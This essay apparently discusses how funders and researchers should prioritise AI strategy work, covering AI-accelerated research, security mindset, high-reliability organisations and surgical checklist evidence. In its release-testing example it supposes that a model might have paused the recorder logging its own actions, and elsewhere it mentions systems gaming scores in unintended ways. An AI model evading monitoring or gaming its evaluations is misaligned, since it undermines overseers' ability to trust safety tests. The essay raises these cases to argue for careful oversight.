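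These attitudes would lead the funder to different grants. If it thought the strategy was settled, it might pay for more screening of synthetic DNA orders. If it put big things first, it might pay for the constitution. If it put curiosity first, it would back whatever question its best researchers found most interesting. The memo accepts a role for each attitude but recommends that more strategy research focus on early questions.

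Its own proposal is partly a filter and partly an attitude. The filter is strict, "ruthlessly excluding questions which can be excluded", but it doesn't rank the questions that remain. If one applicant wants to study near-term coups and another wants to study near-term biological attacks, both projects pass the filter, and the funder still has no reason to prefer either.

Researchers have to rely on habits of thought to choose among the remaining questions, and the memo suggests several. One is to imagine being a year into an explosion of AI progress that has gone badly wrong, and to ask what you wish you had understood earlier. Another is to look for points where people whose judgement you trust strongly disagree. One reader commented that the memo left them feeling they had made major mistakes in prioritising their work, so a filter can change what someone does even without giving them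 a complete list.

### How much later help reduces the value of work today

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the argument would hold if people knew which topics would receive over a hundred times as much work before anyone needed the answers. They don't know this, which weakens the case for waiting.

Let V be the value of some work today if no AI help arrives, and q the chance that AI increases the total work on the topic a hundredfold in time. If those are the only two possibilities, the expected value of the work is

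(1 − q) × V + q × V / 100

| Chance of hundredfold help (q) | Share of the original value that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 2.0% |

A 50 per cent chance of help roughly halves the value of a project, and a 90 per cent chance cuts it to about a tenth. Ord points out that the best project in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another. A researcher whose best idea concerns a late-stage topic may therefore be right to pursue it even if its value is halved. He concludes that timing should influence the choice of topic but shouldn't rule a topic out by itself.

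Ord also applied the calculation to a whole portfolio. If returns are logarithmic, total effort on equally important topics should shrink in the same proportion as the value of the work. Suppose the funder has $16 million for three equally important and tractable topics that nobody has worked on. If it sees no chance of timely AI help on topic A, a 50 per cent chance on B and a 90 per cent chance on C, it should spend about $10 million on A, $5 million on B and $1 million on C.

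This leaves more resources for late-stage topics than a quick first attempt would need. The memo acknowledges that later-stage issues often have the highest stakes, which strengthens Ord's case. If topic C mattered ten times as much as topic A, the two should get about equal resources.

Ord was unsure how best to relax his assumption that AI gives either overwhelming help or none. One way is to add a middle case. Suppose that by the time people need the answer, the total work on a topic is equally likely to be the same as it would have been without AI, ten times as much, or a hundred times as much. If work done today is worth V in the first case, it is worth V/10 in the second and V/100 in the third, an average of 0.37V. Nearly all of that comes from the case without help. Dividing V by the average amount of work, which is 37 times as much, would wrongly give V/37. When the funder decides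 how much to spend now, the chance of little or no help therefore matters much more than how great the help might be.

### Planning for worlds without AI help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's arithmetic but doubted that people should treat the problem simply as a discount. If today's work matters mainly in worlds where AI help doesn't arrive in time, planning for those worlds specifically may be important. For example, if help doesn't arrive because one company automates research internally and never applies it to strategy, outsiders would need a plan they could carry out themselves. An outline meant for AI systems to complete would be of little use. Ord agreed that this approach was technically right, but thought it was easier to follow within a project than when choosing between projects.

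The discount also leaves out how much influence people have in worlds with and without help. With a 50 per cent chance of help, a project keeps about half its estimated value if people have as much influence in worlds without help as the original estimate assumed. If they have three times as much, the project is worth about one and a half times the original estimate, and if they have a third as much, about a sixth. Cotton-Barratt expects worlds without timely help to look significantly worse, but he is unsure where people have more influence. People could also make timely help more likely, for example by building AI tools for strategy research, and Ord agreed that this could be important.

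They also disagreed about whether anyone can be more than 90 per cent confident that help will come. Cotton-Barratt thinks that much confidence is reasonable for some questions. He argues that if AI progress becomes extremely fast, some things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others, and strategic analysis should have become very easy by the time they attempt the hardest ones. Similarly, he says, people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that there would be much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

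Ord thinks few questions justify such confidence, because help could fail to arrive in time for several reasons. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the best tools. They might need the analysis early, so that others have time to absorb the ideas. Or AI might become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophical and conceptual work. If each of these problems independently had only a 5 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 86 per cent.

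The moon example is also a favourable case for waiting, because nearly two centuries separated the early industrial revolution from the first landing. There was much less time with the atomic bomb. The US government committee that advised on its use first met in May 1945, and the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima that August. A funder should be more confident that later researchers will help in time with dividing up galaxies than with a decision that a government might face within months of a technical breakthrough.

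Ord and Cotton-Barratt differ less in practice than their argument might suggest. Cotton-Barratt would commit only part of the field's effort to the assumption that help will arrive. The exact probability, q, matters most for questions that seem very safe to postpone, since raising it from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the remaining value more than fivefold.

### What can't wait

The memo is about strategy research, which consists almost entirely of thinking. Other preparations involve construction, training or persuasion, which extra thinking may do little to speed up. A question can wait only if, once the extra capacity arrives, there will still be time to answer it and act on the answer before the danger comes.

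For example, suppose a biological monitoring network for detecting new pathogens takes four years to build, the extra research capacity arrives in five years, and a serious danger arrives in seven. If the funder waits for better advice, the network will be ready in year nine at the earliest, two years too late. The funder could pay for laboratories and staff now and still postpone some choices, such as which software should analyse the samples.

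Building a coalition also takes time. People need to hear an argument, discuss it and come to trust those making it. The memo treats this as a reason to start early, because coalitions formed early may persist and some people will be slow to defer to AI advice on strategy. Research whose steps depend on one another takes time too, since a hundred extra researchers can't begin step two until someone has finished step one.

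Norms may also become fixed before researchers have good answers. In the discussion of the memo, one reader agreed that detailed questions about AI welfare could wait but thought other work on the subject should start now, mainly to keep bad norms from taking hold. For example, if companies got used to ignoring every sign of distress in AI systems, researchers who later found that some signs were meaningful would have to overturn an established practice. Cheap, reversible precautions might prevent that before anyone knows which systems are conscious. The reader also saw value in starting work on a topic before it attracts wide attention for misleading reasons.

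Starting early also helps because people learn how to automate research by doing it. The same reader compared this to hiring, which is easier when you know how to do the job yourself. A funder that has never paid for good work on power concentration may not recognise a poor AI-written report on it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that even a very incomplete research agenda can direct later AI systems towards a problem. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

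These exceptions are reasonable, but together they could justify almost any project, because nearly any researcher can claim to be clarifying concepts, building a coalition or preparing the ground for AI. Claims to be clarifying concepts are especially hard to check, and one reader of the memo was sceptical of foundational work because it seems the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate. Our funder could ask each applicant to name a decision the work would inform, who will make it and roughly when, and why a later answer would come too late. An applicant doing foundational work might not be able to name one decision, but could still show which early questions depend on the concepts.

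### How well AI systems do research

The case for waiting depends on AI systems becoming good at strategy research in particular. One team of AI safety researchers built a system to automate parts of its own work, and found that the models were extremely capable at building and running well-specified experiments but very poor at interpreting the results and deciding what to study next. The system was unhelpful for the conceptual work that took most of the researchers' time, which was thinking through threats, designing experiments and analysing results. By the time they had reduced a project to a clear objective that a model could pursue, they had done most of the work.

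Suppose a team spends 60 per cent of its time on conceptual work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, and AI speeds up only the other 40 per cent, by a factor of 100. The whole job then takes 60.4 per cent as long as before, so the team's output rises by about two thirds. That is a large gain for a research team but far short of the hundredfold increase that marks the end of the early period. To reach that, AI would have to speed up the conceptual work too.

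This is one team's experience with its own tools, and newer models or better tools could do better. But we have a more general reason to expect uneven progress. Ord notes that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works for a limited set of skills. Developers need a way to verify success and enough commercial interest to justify a lot of training. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but nobody can quickly check whether a plan to prevent power concentration was right. People who judge AI by its progress in coding may therefore overestimate its progress in strategy.

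More computing power may not produce proportionally more research either. Ord gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which can work with about a million tokens, or fragments of text, at once. Beyond that, it has to compress its earlier thinking into a summary, and he guesses that further thinking then produces somewhat less. Running ten copies in parallel doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because each copy can see only summaries of what the others are doing. He thinks the effect is real but hard to determine precisely.

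Nobody can therefore say confidently when the early period will end. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there is too little evidence to tell when AI will have transformative effects, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide work among themselves than for what any one of them does. The funder could test the premise by giving AI systems strategy questions that experts have already answered in unpublished work, then asking other experts to compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. It should also test whether the systems can choose worthwhile questions, since that was one of the safety team's main difficulties.

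Even a system that passed both tests shouldn't settle every question. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* distinguishes the questions that AI can answer well and safely from those that people ought to answer themselves, and warns against mistaking either kind for the other. For example, an AI system might predict how much a surveillance programme would reduce the risk of biological attack. The people who would live under the programme should decide how much privacy to give up for that reduction, and they may need years of argument to do so.

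## How a mindset or way of working guides decisions

People rely on their way of working when a decision can't wait for better-equipped researchers, or when nobody foresaw it and so it isn't on any list. Their way of working guides these decisions in four fairly specific ways, each different from how a ranked list would guide them.

| Job | With a ranked list | With an orientation |
|---|---|---|
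| Directing attention | People check the dangers on the list | People look into whatever surprises them |
| Supplying a default | The top item gets the next hour or dollar | A standing rule settles what happens if nobody can make a case either way |
| Ruling actions out | Poor options rank too low to get money | People refuse certain actions whatever the promised benefit |
| Stopping to ask | Events chosen in advance trigger a review | People call for help when they can't explain what they see |

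A list is a good way to direct attention when people already know the dangers. An inspector with ten hours and ten listed risks can spend an hour on each, but will miss an eleventh. Setting aside two hours to look for anything unusual leaves 48 minutes for each listed risk, but the inspector might then notice the eleventh.

People often run out of time or evidence, and their decision can then depend on the default. Suppose a committee of five is deciding whether to release an AI model. Two members are satisfied that it is safe, one objects and two can't tell. With these votes, the committee will release the model if its rule is to release unless a majority objects, but will hold it back if its rule is to hold back unless a majority is satisfied.

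Limits on action help protect against a weakness of scoring: a large enough claim about the stakes can outweigh everything else. In the ranking formula, multiplying S by ten multiplies the score by ten. A project to give one company control of all AI monitoring could therefore rank first if its backers made the danger sound bad enough. A funder that refuses to create unchecked power can reject the project without disputing their claim about the danger, though it will sometimes reject a project that would have turned out well.

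The habit of stopping to ask when you can't explain something resembles a signpost, but it also covers events that nobody has imagined, as long as people are willing to admit they can't explain them.

### An odd result the day before a release

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model tomorrow, and the model has passed the tests for all 20 risks on the test team's list. This afternoon, an engineer notices that in 3 of 500 test runs, the record of the model's actions has an eleven-second gap. The model's answers in those runs are correct, and the list doesn't mention gaps in the record.

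Going by the list, the team would release the model, but its habits lead it to wait. The engineer treats the gap as a symptom, even though nothing went visibly wrong. By default, the team holds a release until someone has explained every odd result. It doesn't let anyone keep repeating the runs until the gap disappears and then report only the clean ones. It takes the question to the programmer who wrote the recording software rather than to the most senior manager.

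If the programmer finds that the recorder pauses whenever its disk is full, the release can go ahead on time. If he finds that the model paused the recorder, the team can no longer trust any of the 20 passes, because they all depend on the same record.

The team can check whether the habit is worth its cost. Suppose a full investigation costs $2 million, and releasing a model with a serious hidden fault would cost $500 million. If the investigation always finds such a fault, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 0.4 per cent. The team only has to judge whether the chance is above that threshold, not estimate it exactly.

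False alarms could still make the team give up the habit. If only one odd result in 1,000 is serious, a week's delay would cost $2 million per odd result to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. A quick first check solves much of this problem. Suppose it takes an hour, costs $5,000 and clears 95 per cent of odd results without ever clearing a serious one. The average cost per odd result then falls to $105,000, about a fifth of the expected loss it prevents.

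Afterwards the team would probably add gaps in the record to its list as item 21, so the next team to find a gap would need less judgement.

### Two sound proposals and money for one

Suppose our funder has $5 million left and two proposals that each need all of it. One would train government staff to evaluate AI systems. The other would help small suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

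The funder asks how each project could fail. The trained staff might leave for industry, and attackers might buy from suppliers abroad, but both applicants have reasonable answers. By default, the funder declines anything it doesn't understand, but it understands both projects. Neither project gives anyone dangerous power, and the funder could end either after a year. It consults an expert in each field, and each expert recommends the project in their own field.

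The habits don't settle the choice between these two proposals, because they only sort proposals into acceptable and unacceptable, and both are acceptable. They may have helped earlier to rule out most of the other applicants.

If the funder thinks training would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points and screening by 0.05, tossing a coin to choose between them would lower it by 0.035 points on average, 30 per cent less than choosing screening. Even a rough comparison would help. If each estimate is subject to the threefold error used earlier, screening is the better project in about 83 per cent of cases.

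Putting more effort into the same habits might mislead the funder. A reviewer with a background in biology may think of six ways the screening project could fail and only two for the training project. That difference mostly reflects what she knows, so it is a poor reason to prefer the training project.

Habits were enough to settle the release decision because the team was missing a fact it could find out, and waiting a day would do little harm and was easy to reverse. But waiting briefly won't let the funder find out which of two good projects does more good.

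### The security mindset

The most influential model for these habits in AI safety comes from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes an ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants by post. His friend was surprised that ants could be mailed. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a customer gave.

Schneier argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. One student on a security course noticed that she could collect her car from a dealership by giving only her surname, and asked whether a thief could do the same. Working out whether the dealership's insurance would cover the loss takes expertise, but someone has to notice the problem first. Schneier thinks teaching people cryptography is much easier than teaching them to notice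 such problems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* applies this to AI and criticizes researchers for often asking how a solution will work rather than how it will fail. In the 2017 Arbital article *AI safety mindset*, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky develops the idea into a set of working habits. He argues that researchers should presume every proposal is flawed, including their own, until it has survived a sustained attack. They should show their proposals to outsiders, because people are reluctant to look hard for faults in their own designs. They should also prefer simple designs, whose consequences they can work out mathematically.

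One of his examples shows why good answers to the obvious questions aren't enough. A builder puts a password-checking program in a fortress with 12 keys and proves that the program can reply only "yep" or "nope". But the program compares the guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right.

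A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. An attacker who can measure how long each refusal takes needs at most 26 tries for each letter, or 520 altogether. Repeating each try 1,000 times to average out random delays brings the total to only 520,000. A reviewer using a risk list that covered break-ins, bribery and lucky guesses would have passed this system. Standard precautions, such as limiting how often anyone can guess, would have made the attack much harder even if nobody had foreseen it.

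Yudkowsky also wants designers to treat exotic failures as major faults. If the software on a space probe would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would fix it, even though the planets will never line up during the mission. The crash shows that the design is wrong, and it might be wrong in other ways. The team that found gaps in its test record reasoned the same way. Yudkowsky concedes that the same effort might be a poor use of limited resources for an ordinary word processor. So someone still has to judge the stakes before deciding how strictly to apply the habit.

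Critics doubt that a security mindset transfers well to AI. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that most fields are unlike computer security. Parents don't raise children with a security mindset, for example, and a model in training has no adversary like those who attack computer systems. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article separated two assumptions that Yudkowsky tends to combine. It is reasonable to assume that a system searching hard for a high score may find unwelcome ways to get one, but far more speculative to assume that training any impressive system may produce a malicious superintelligence. The team with the gaps in its record needs only the first assumption, which developers can test by looking for cases where a model gets a high score in an unintended way.

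Teaching the mindset is another problem. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky has an expert explain that the mindset has an easier half and a much harder half, and that people who learn only the easier half overestimate their safety. She adds that the internet would look very different if people could learn the mindset from a few platitudes.

### High-reliability organisations

Security specialists expect an intelligent attacker. Other people have learned similar habits from fires, reactors and aircraft. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, studied what they call high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than their dangerous work would lead one to expect. They identify five principles:

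- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They are wary when a new event looks like a familiar one.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** They pay close attention to what is happening on the front line.
- **Commitment to resilience.** They keep errors small and practise recovering from them.
- **Deference to expertise.** The person who knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

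NASA's handling of the space shuttle Columbia shows what the second principle is meant to prevent. In January 2003, debris struck the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Managers called the event "almost in-family", a term for a problem largely understood from earlier flights. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing all seven people on board.

In Weick and Sutcliffe's main example, a crew of 20 set out on 4 May 2000 to burn 300 acres of Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico, to remove grass and dead wood that could feed a larger fire. The burn boss, who led the crew, had rated the burn's complexity with a scale that someone had posted online by mistake. That scale added three points to the total for each high rating instead of the correct five. The correct scale would have shown that the burn was moderately to highly complex and needed more people. The burn boss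 was not qualified to lead a highly complex burn.

That evening the crew couldn't put out the inner edge of the boundary strip. Around midnight the burn boss sent 15 exhausted firefighters down the mountain, which left six. At 3 a.m. he asked for 20 fresh people, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who started at seven. When the request got through after 7.30, the dispatch office replied that it could release people only for a fire that had already escaped, but the burn boss needed them to prevent an escape. The fire escaped at one o'clock that afternoon, and on Sunday winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it into Los Alamos. It burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and caused $1 billion in damage.

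No single sign looked like a disaster. Weick and Sutcliffe argue that people usually respond weakly to weak signs, though a strong response would take less effort at that stage than later. The dispatch office also used the declaration of an escaped fire as its signpost, but that declaration could come only after the best time to act. Deference to expertise might have helped, because the man at the fire knew more than the man at the desk. But deference can also go wrong. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took charge on Friday morning, and Weick and Sutcliffe suggest that others may have stopped checking for problems because they assumed he would notice them.

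This account is persuasive but proves little about cause. An official inquiry found that the crew's judgements had not been unreasonable given what they knew, and small warnings are much easier to recognise after a disaster. The early researchers also chose organisations that were already reliable. To show cause, they would need to know how many other organisations had the same habits and still had serious accidents.

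Weick and Sutcliffe argue in a short article, also called *Managing the Unexpected*, that planning a response in advance discourages managers from noticing what is unusual about an event. That criticism applies more to rigid plans than to plans in general, since high-reliability organisations also imagine worst cases and run drills. A drill can teach people to improvise if the organiser changes something each time.

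Some AI safety researchers have wanted to bring this culture into AI companies. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. Eight named technical solutions, seven named regulation, and six named spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among developers. One comparison was with nuclear reactors, whose builders can't rely on trial and error because the first serious error could be a disaster.

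These figures show which ideas came to the experts' minds a few years ago. McLean didn't ask everyone about a safety mindset, so the other 11 experts didn't necessarily reject it. He approached people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but none were available, so the sample leaves out the group most closely associated with the security mindset.

### Building a field of capable people

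Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in 2020 that much of the value of AI governance research comes from building a field of capable people, and less from answering questions chosen in advance. A funder who takes this view looks first at who will learn to do good work, and then at what they will study.

Suppose a funder could spend $5 million on either a definitive report on one question or a small group of trained researchers. The report is worth 10 units if its question still matters in five years and nothing otherwise. The researchers would produce less polished work, worth 4 units, on whatever question matters then. The funder should pay for the report only if its question is more than 40 per cent likely to still matter.

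Four of McLean's 17 experts thought that anything that improves society's understanding of AI is reliably helpful. Richard Ngo, who took part in the same interviews, said he mostly tries not to predict how understanding will help, because in the history of science plans constantly fail and people make discoveries by accident. This is a reasonable case for giving good researchers freedom, but it doesn't show how many of them the field needs or whether they should train in biology or law.

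### Virtue and caution about power

Some people who work on AI strategy feel pulled between two outlooks. One emphasises getting things done, on the view that the problems are urgent and some people in power are irresponsible, so refusing to seek influence leaves decisions to worse people. The other emphasises honesty, cooperation and wariness of power, on the view that people overestimate how well they would use power.

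People who have become more cautious say this is partly because of personal experience. They have seen people gain influence for altruistic purposes and then not use it as they said they would. They have also noticed small lapses in honesty, dismissed them, and later seen the same people do worse. These memories are weak evidence because lapses that led to nothing are easier to forget.

Each decision affects both the world and the habits of the person who makes it, and those habits affect many later decisions. Suppose a small exaggeration wins $200,000 for a good project, but makes its author two percentage points more likely to exaggerate in each of the next 50 reports. That adds one further exaggeration on average. If a further exaggeration costs $300,000 in lost trust, the first one does more harm than good on average.

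In practice, this outlook mainly rules out some actions and provides defaults. A funder who held it would reject plans that give anyone lasting control without a means of correction, and would leave choices with the people affected unless there was a strong reason not to. Some supporters draw on the writer Virginia Postrel, who contrasts "dynamism", a world of experiment and competition, with "stasis", a world where people value control. They worry that a single tightly controlled AI project, even one that prevented a catastrophe, might end the experiments through which societies discover their mistakes.

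People with a more urgent outlook reply that dynamism is worthless if everyone is dead. Supporters of caution mostly accept this, but the two groups disagree about how often preventing disaster requires concentrated power, which no one can determine by being virtuous.

### Do ways of working change outcomes?

Most of the measured evidence comes from hospitals. The management researcher Timothy Vogus reports in *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) that high-reliability habits are consistently associated with fewer medication errors and falls. An association alone can't show which came first. Staff may rate their ward's habits highly because it hasn't had an accident for years.

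Vogus describes a children's intensive care unit that gained the habits and then lost them. A new leader took over the struggling unit, introduced joint rounds for different professions, and let respiratory therapists decide questions about breathing even when a doctor outranked them. The unit became highly reliable. When the leader left, people went back to keeping to their own roles, and performance fell again. This case is more informative than a comparison of different hospitals because much about the unit stayed the same. But it is a single unit, and the leader may have brought other skills that mattered as much.

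A written checklist might make such habits less dependent on one person. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including asking everyone in the operating theatre to introduce themselves by name and role. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals. Neither study assigned hospitals at random.

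| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% → 7% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half and complications by over a third. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The Ontario figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent, so a modest benefit is possible, but a fall of nearly half, like the one in 2009, is far outside that range. If the fall observed in Ontario was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

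One explanation is that many Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist in form only. The province made it mandatory, and hospitals reported their own compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that teams were using it every time. The checklist has team members introduce themselves, which may make it easier for a nurse to object when something looks wrong. If the team skips the introductions and someone ticks the box after the operation, the record looks the same but the nurse is no more likely to speak up.

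If proper use of the checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the eight hospitals, and just ticking the boxes does nothing, Ontario's fall of about 8.5 per cent would mean that teams used it properly in just under one operation in five. That is possible, but the calculation assumes that the checklist caused the whole improvement in 2009. The eight hospitals may have been improving anyway, or their staff may have worked more carefully because researchers were collecting data. They also started with a death rate about twice as high as Ontario's, which left more room for improvement.

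Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a related debate about whether the original improvement in outcomes came from the checklist itself or from the accompanying change in culture. It points out that outcomes improved even though teams didn't complete every item. *Surgical checklists* notes evidence that the checklist improved safety culture among theatre staff. If so, the two explanations overlap, and a hospital that copies the list without the conversations may miss much of the benefit.

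Blaming poor adoption can also become an excuse that no result could refute. Studies that introduced the checklist with more care give a fairer test, and their results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients whose surgical teams received training and coaching. Deaths didn't fall (0.9 per cent before and 1.0 per cent after). Wound infections fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent after bowel surgery but didn't change significantly after any of six other kinds of surgery. Even if the checklist did nothing, seven independent tests would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

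A smaller example shows how paperwork can improve without much change in care. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes a study, rated at high risk of bias, of a checklist for urinary catheters in emergency departments. After staff began using it, the share of catheters with a doctor's order rose from 43 to 63 per cent. However, staff recorded a reason for the catheter no more often than before, and the increase in appropriate use was not statistically significant.

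Organisations can adopt the vocabulary of a mindset in the same way. Vogus and colleagues discuss a health system that combined several existing safety tools and expected them to produce high reliability. Staff took "commitment to resilience" to mean coping with stress individually, when it was supposed to mean recovering from errors together. Vogus says researchers still lack tested methods for making an unreliable organisation reliable, and he wants randomised trials.

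He has seen better results when people apply the habits to one specific problem. For example, a heart clinic was missing the medical history of perhaps one patient in ten before a procedure. Staff began meeting as soon as a history was missing to ask what had gone wrong. They found that colleagues had often pointed out the missing history but nobody had listened. The clinic's own data then showed an improvement.

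An AI developer could have the same trouble with its rule about odd test results. If every one must be explained before release, a tired engineer can satisfy the rule by writing "software fault" beside each without investigating. You can't tell from the number of reports whether this is happening. Vogus regards more reports of errors and near misses as a sign of a safer culture, but they could also mean that more is going wrong.

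The developer could estimate how many faults each team misses by planting some. Suppose one team reports 40 real faults in a year and a second reports 10. Someone outside the teams then hides 20 harmless faults in each team's test results, and the first team reports 16 of them while the second reports 4. If real faults are about as easy to spot as planted ones, the first team catches about 80 per cent of real faults and the second about 20 per cent. Both teams therefore had about 50 real faults, and the second missed about 40 of them.

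## Whether a mindset can replace comparing options

Good habits were enough to hold back a doubtful release, but our funder couldn't use them to choose between two sound projects. Some people think this matters less than it seems, because those who want to do good already rely too much on comparing options. Others think a movement that plays down comparison will never get anything done. The two sides argued in 2026 in the discussion under *What is integral altruism?*, in which the small integral altruism network introduced itself to effective altruists.

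### Integral altruism and its critics

The founders start from "radical uncertainty", a term they take from a book by Mervyn King and John Kay. It describes situations that further research couldn't resolve even in principle, where nobody can list all the options or futures and things can happen that nobody had conceived of. This is a stronger claim than deep uncertainty, which also covers ignorance that research might cure. The founders conclude that people should draw on several ways of thinking and treat effective altruism as one of them. A workshop in the summer of 2025 produced five tentative principles, which they published as *Some principles for integral altruism*:

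- **Full-spectrum knowing.** Combine evidence and formal reasoning with intuition and experience, and learn which questions call for which.
- **Moving at the speed of wisdom.** Judge when to act and when to wait, consult the people affected, and avoid seeking power unnecessarily.
- **Decoupling and recoupling.** Isolate a problem to study it, but also look at how it connects with other problems.
- **Practising fractal altruism.** Balance large-scale impact with friendship, family and beauty.
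- **Inner work, outer change.** Treat psychological growth as a foundation for helping others, so that compassion replaces guilt as the motive.

The founders also criticize effective altruism for a bias to action that may have done harm. They cite a faster AI race and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes before a jury convicted him of fraud. They don't argue for this criticism, because they wrote the post to describe their views and not to persuade. The claim about the race is part of the unresolved dispute over whether early AI safety work backfired. FTX is a weaker example, because a person can be patient and still commit fraud.

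Whether waiting helps depends on how much people learn from it. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of helping by an amount m and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, so its expected value is 0.2m. Six months of consultation would raise the chance of helping but shrink the project's effect, good or bad, by a quarter. If the chance rises to 70 per cent, the expected value rises to 0.3m. If it rises to only 62 per cent, the expected value falls to 0.18m, and the funder would have done better to act at once.

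The main critic in the discussion thought the network's advice would never lead to a choice, because every recommendation broadens people's view, with more intuition, more openness and more frames, and none covers when to stop. At some point, the critic argued, people must drop options and commit to something that may be wrong. The critic admitted that metrics are always flawed but thought people must accept the flaws in order to act.

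The funder would meet this problem if it looked at its three causes from three perspectives and each gave a different order:

| Perspective | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal estimates | Misalignment | Biological attack | Concentration of power |
| Practitioners' experience | Biological attack | Concentration of power | Misalignment |
| Study of the whole system | Concentration of power | Misalignment | Biological attack |

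Two of the three perspectives put misalignment above biological attack, two put biological attack above concentration of power, and two put concentration of power above misalignment. These majority preferences form a cycle, so a vote cannot rank the three risks. Formal estimates alone would have given the funder an answer, though perhaps a wrong one.

A member of the network replied that integral altruists don't want to avoid choosing. They want more tools to choose from, because the best tool depends on the person and the problem. For example, a wide view of a problem improves understanding but makes progress harder, and a narrow view does the reverse, so people should deliberately choose how wide a view to take. The network as a whole doesn't commit to either view, but its members and their projects can.

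That answers the charge that integral altruists can't commit. It doesn't help the funder much, because the choice of perspective determines which option in the table comes out on top, and the principles don't explain how to choose one. The founders say the principles are still abstract and hope to make them a better guide to action. The record of related movements is not encouraging so far. One supporter conceded that the people who study the "metacrisis", the idea that the world's large problems share deeper causes, have no successes yet by effective altruism's standards and have mostly ignored the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon.

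The critic was partly persuaded and listed methods that seemed to fit the network's spirit. One was adaptive management, which the ecologist C. S. Holling developed in the 1970s for systems that nobody fully understands. Managers treat each action as an experiment, and in the active version they run competing approaches, including some they expect to do worse. Our funder could give $1 million to a group that offers DNA suppliers free screening software and $1 million to one that trains their staff, and a year later count how many suppliers screen their orders. This method does turn several perspectives into a decision, but it does so by comparing results on a metric.

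### What cost-effectiveness contributes to AI safety

Another critic, Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, objected that the network seemed to give up the grounding in cost-effectiveness that made effective altruism good. Ngo thought this was historically wrong. He argued that reasoning about cost-effectiveness had made it harder for the movement to turn to AI safety, and that intellectual openness had helped most with that shift.

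Dickens answered that he focuses on AI safety because of its cost-effectiveness. He said that nobody can estimate this precisely, but that it is easy to show that, on any plausible assumptions, the work does orders of magnitude more good per dollar than GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The exception is that the work might do net harm, as he thinks much of the AI safety work close to effective altruism has. In that case, he could say only that its effects are larger than GiveDirectly's, for better or worse.

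Ngo then explained why he thinks the concept is "simply not very useful" in AI safety. He argued that talent is much scarcer than money, and money can't buy it. Funders can't easily tell who will do good research, or even which finished research was good. Much of the effort goes into not making things worse. It is also unclear what to measure, because once people start valuing the far future, almost any metric will rank some strange project above keeping humans alive.

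When researchers are scarcer than money, a funder should compare projects by how much good they do per researcher, not per dollar. Suppose project X costs $2 million, needs one excellent researcher for a year and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Project Y costs $1 million, needs three such researchers and lowers the risk by 0.015 points. Y does three times as much good as X per dollar, but X does twice as much good as Y per researcher. A funder with plenty of money and few researchers should therefore pick X. Ngo is right that a ranking by dollars would mislead this funder, but the funder still has to compare the projects to find out that X is the better choice.

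The difficulty of judging research is a more serious problem. In the earlier case of ten projects, one worth 100 units of good and the rest 1 unit each, choosing one by lottery would yield 10.9 units on average. Reviewers who find the best project one time in five would raise that to 20.8, so even poor judgement can nearly double the result. But if applicants learn to write proposals that impress reviewers, and the reviewers then find the best project only one time in twenty, the average falls to about 6, which is worse than the lottery. If nobody can recognise good research even afterwards, the funder can't tell whether its reviewers are doing better or worse than a lottery would.

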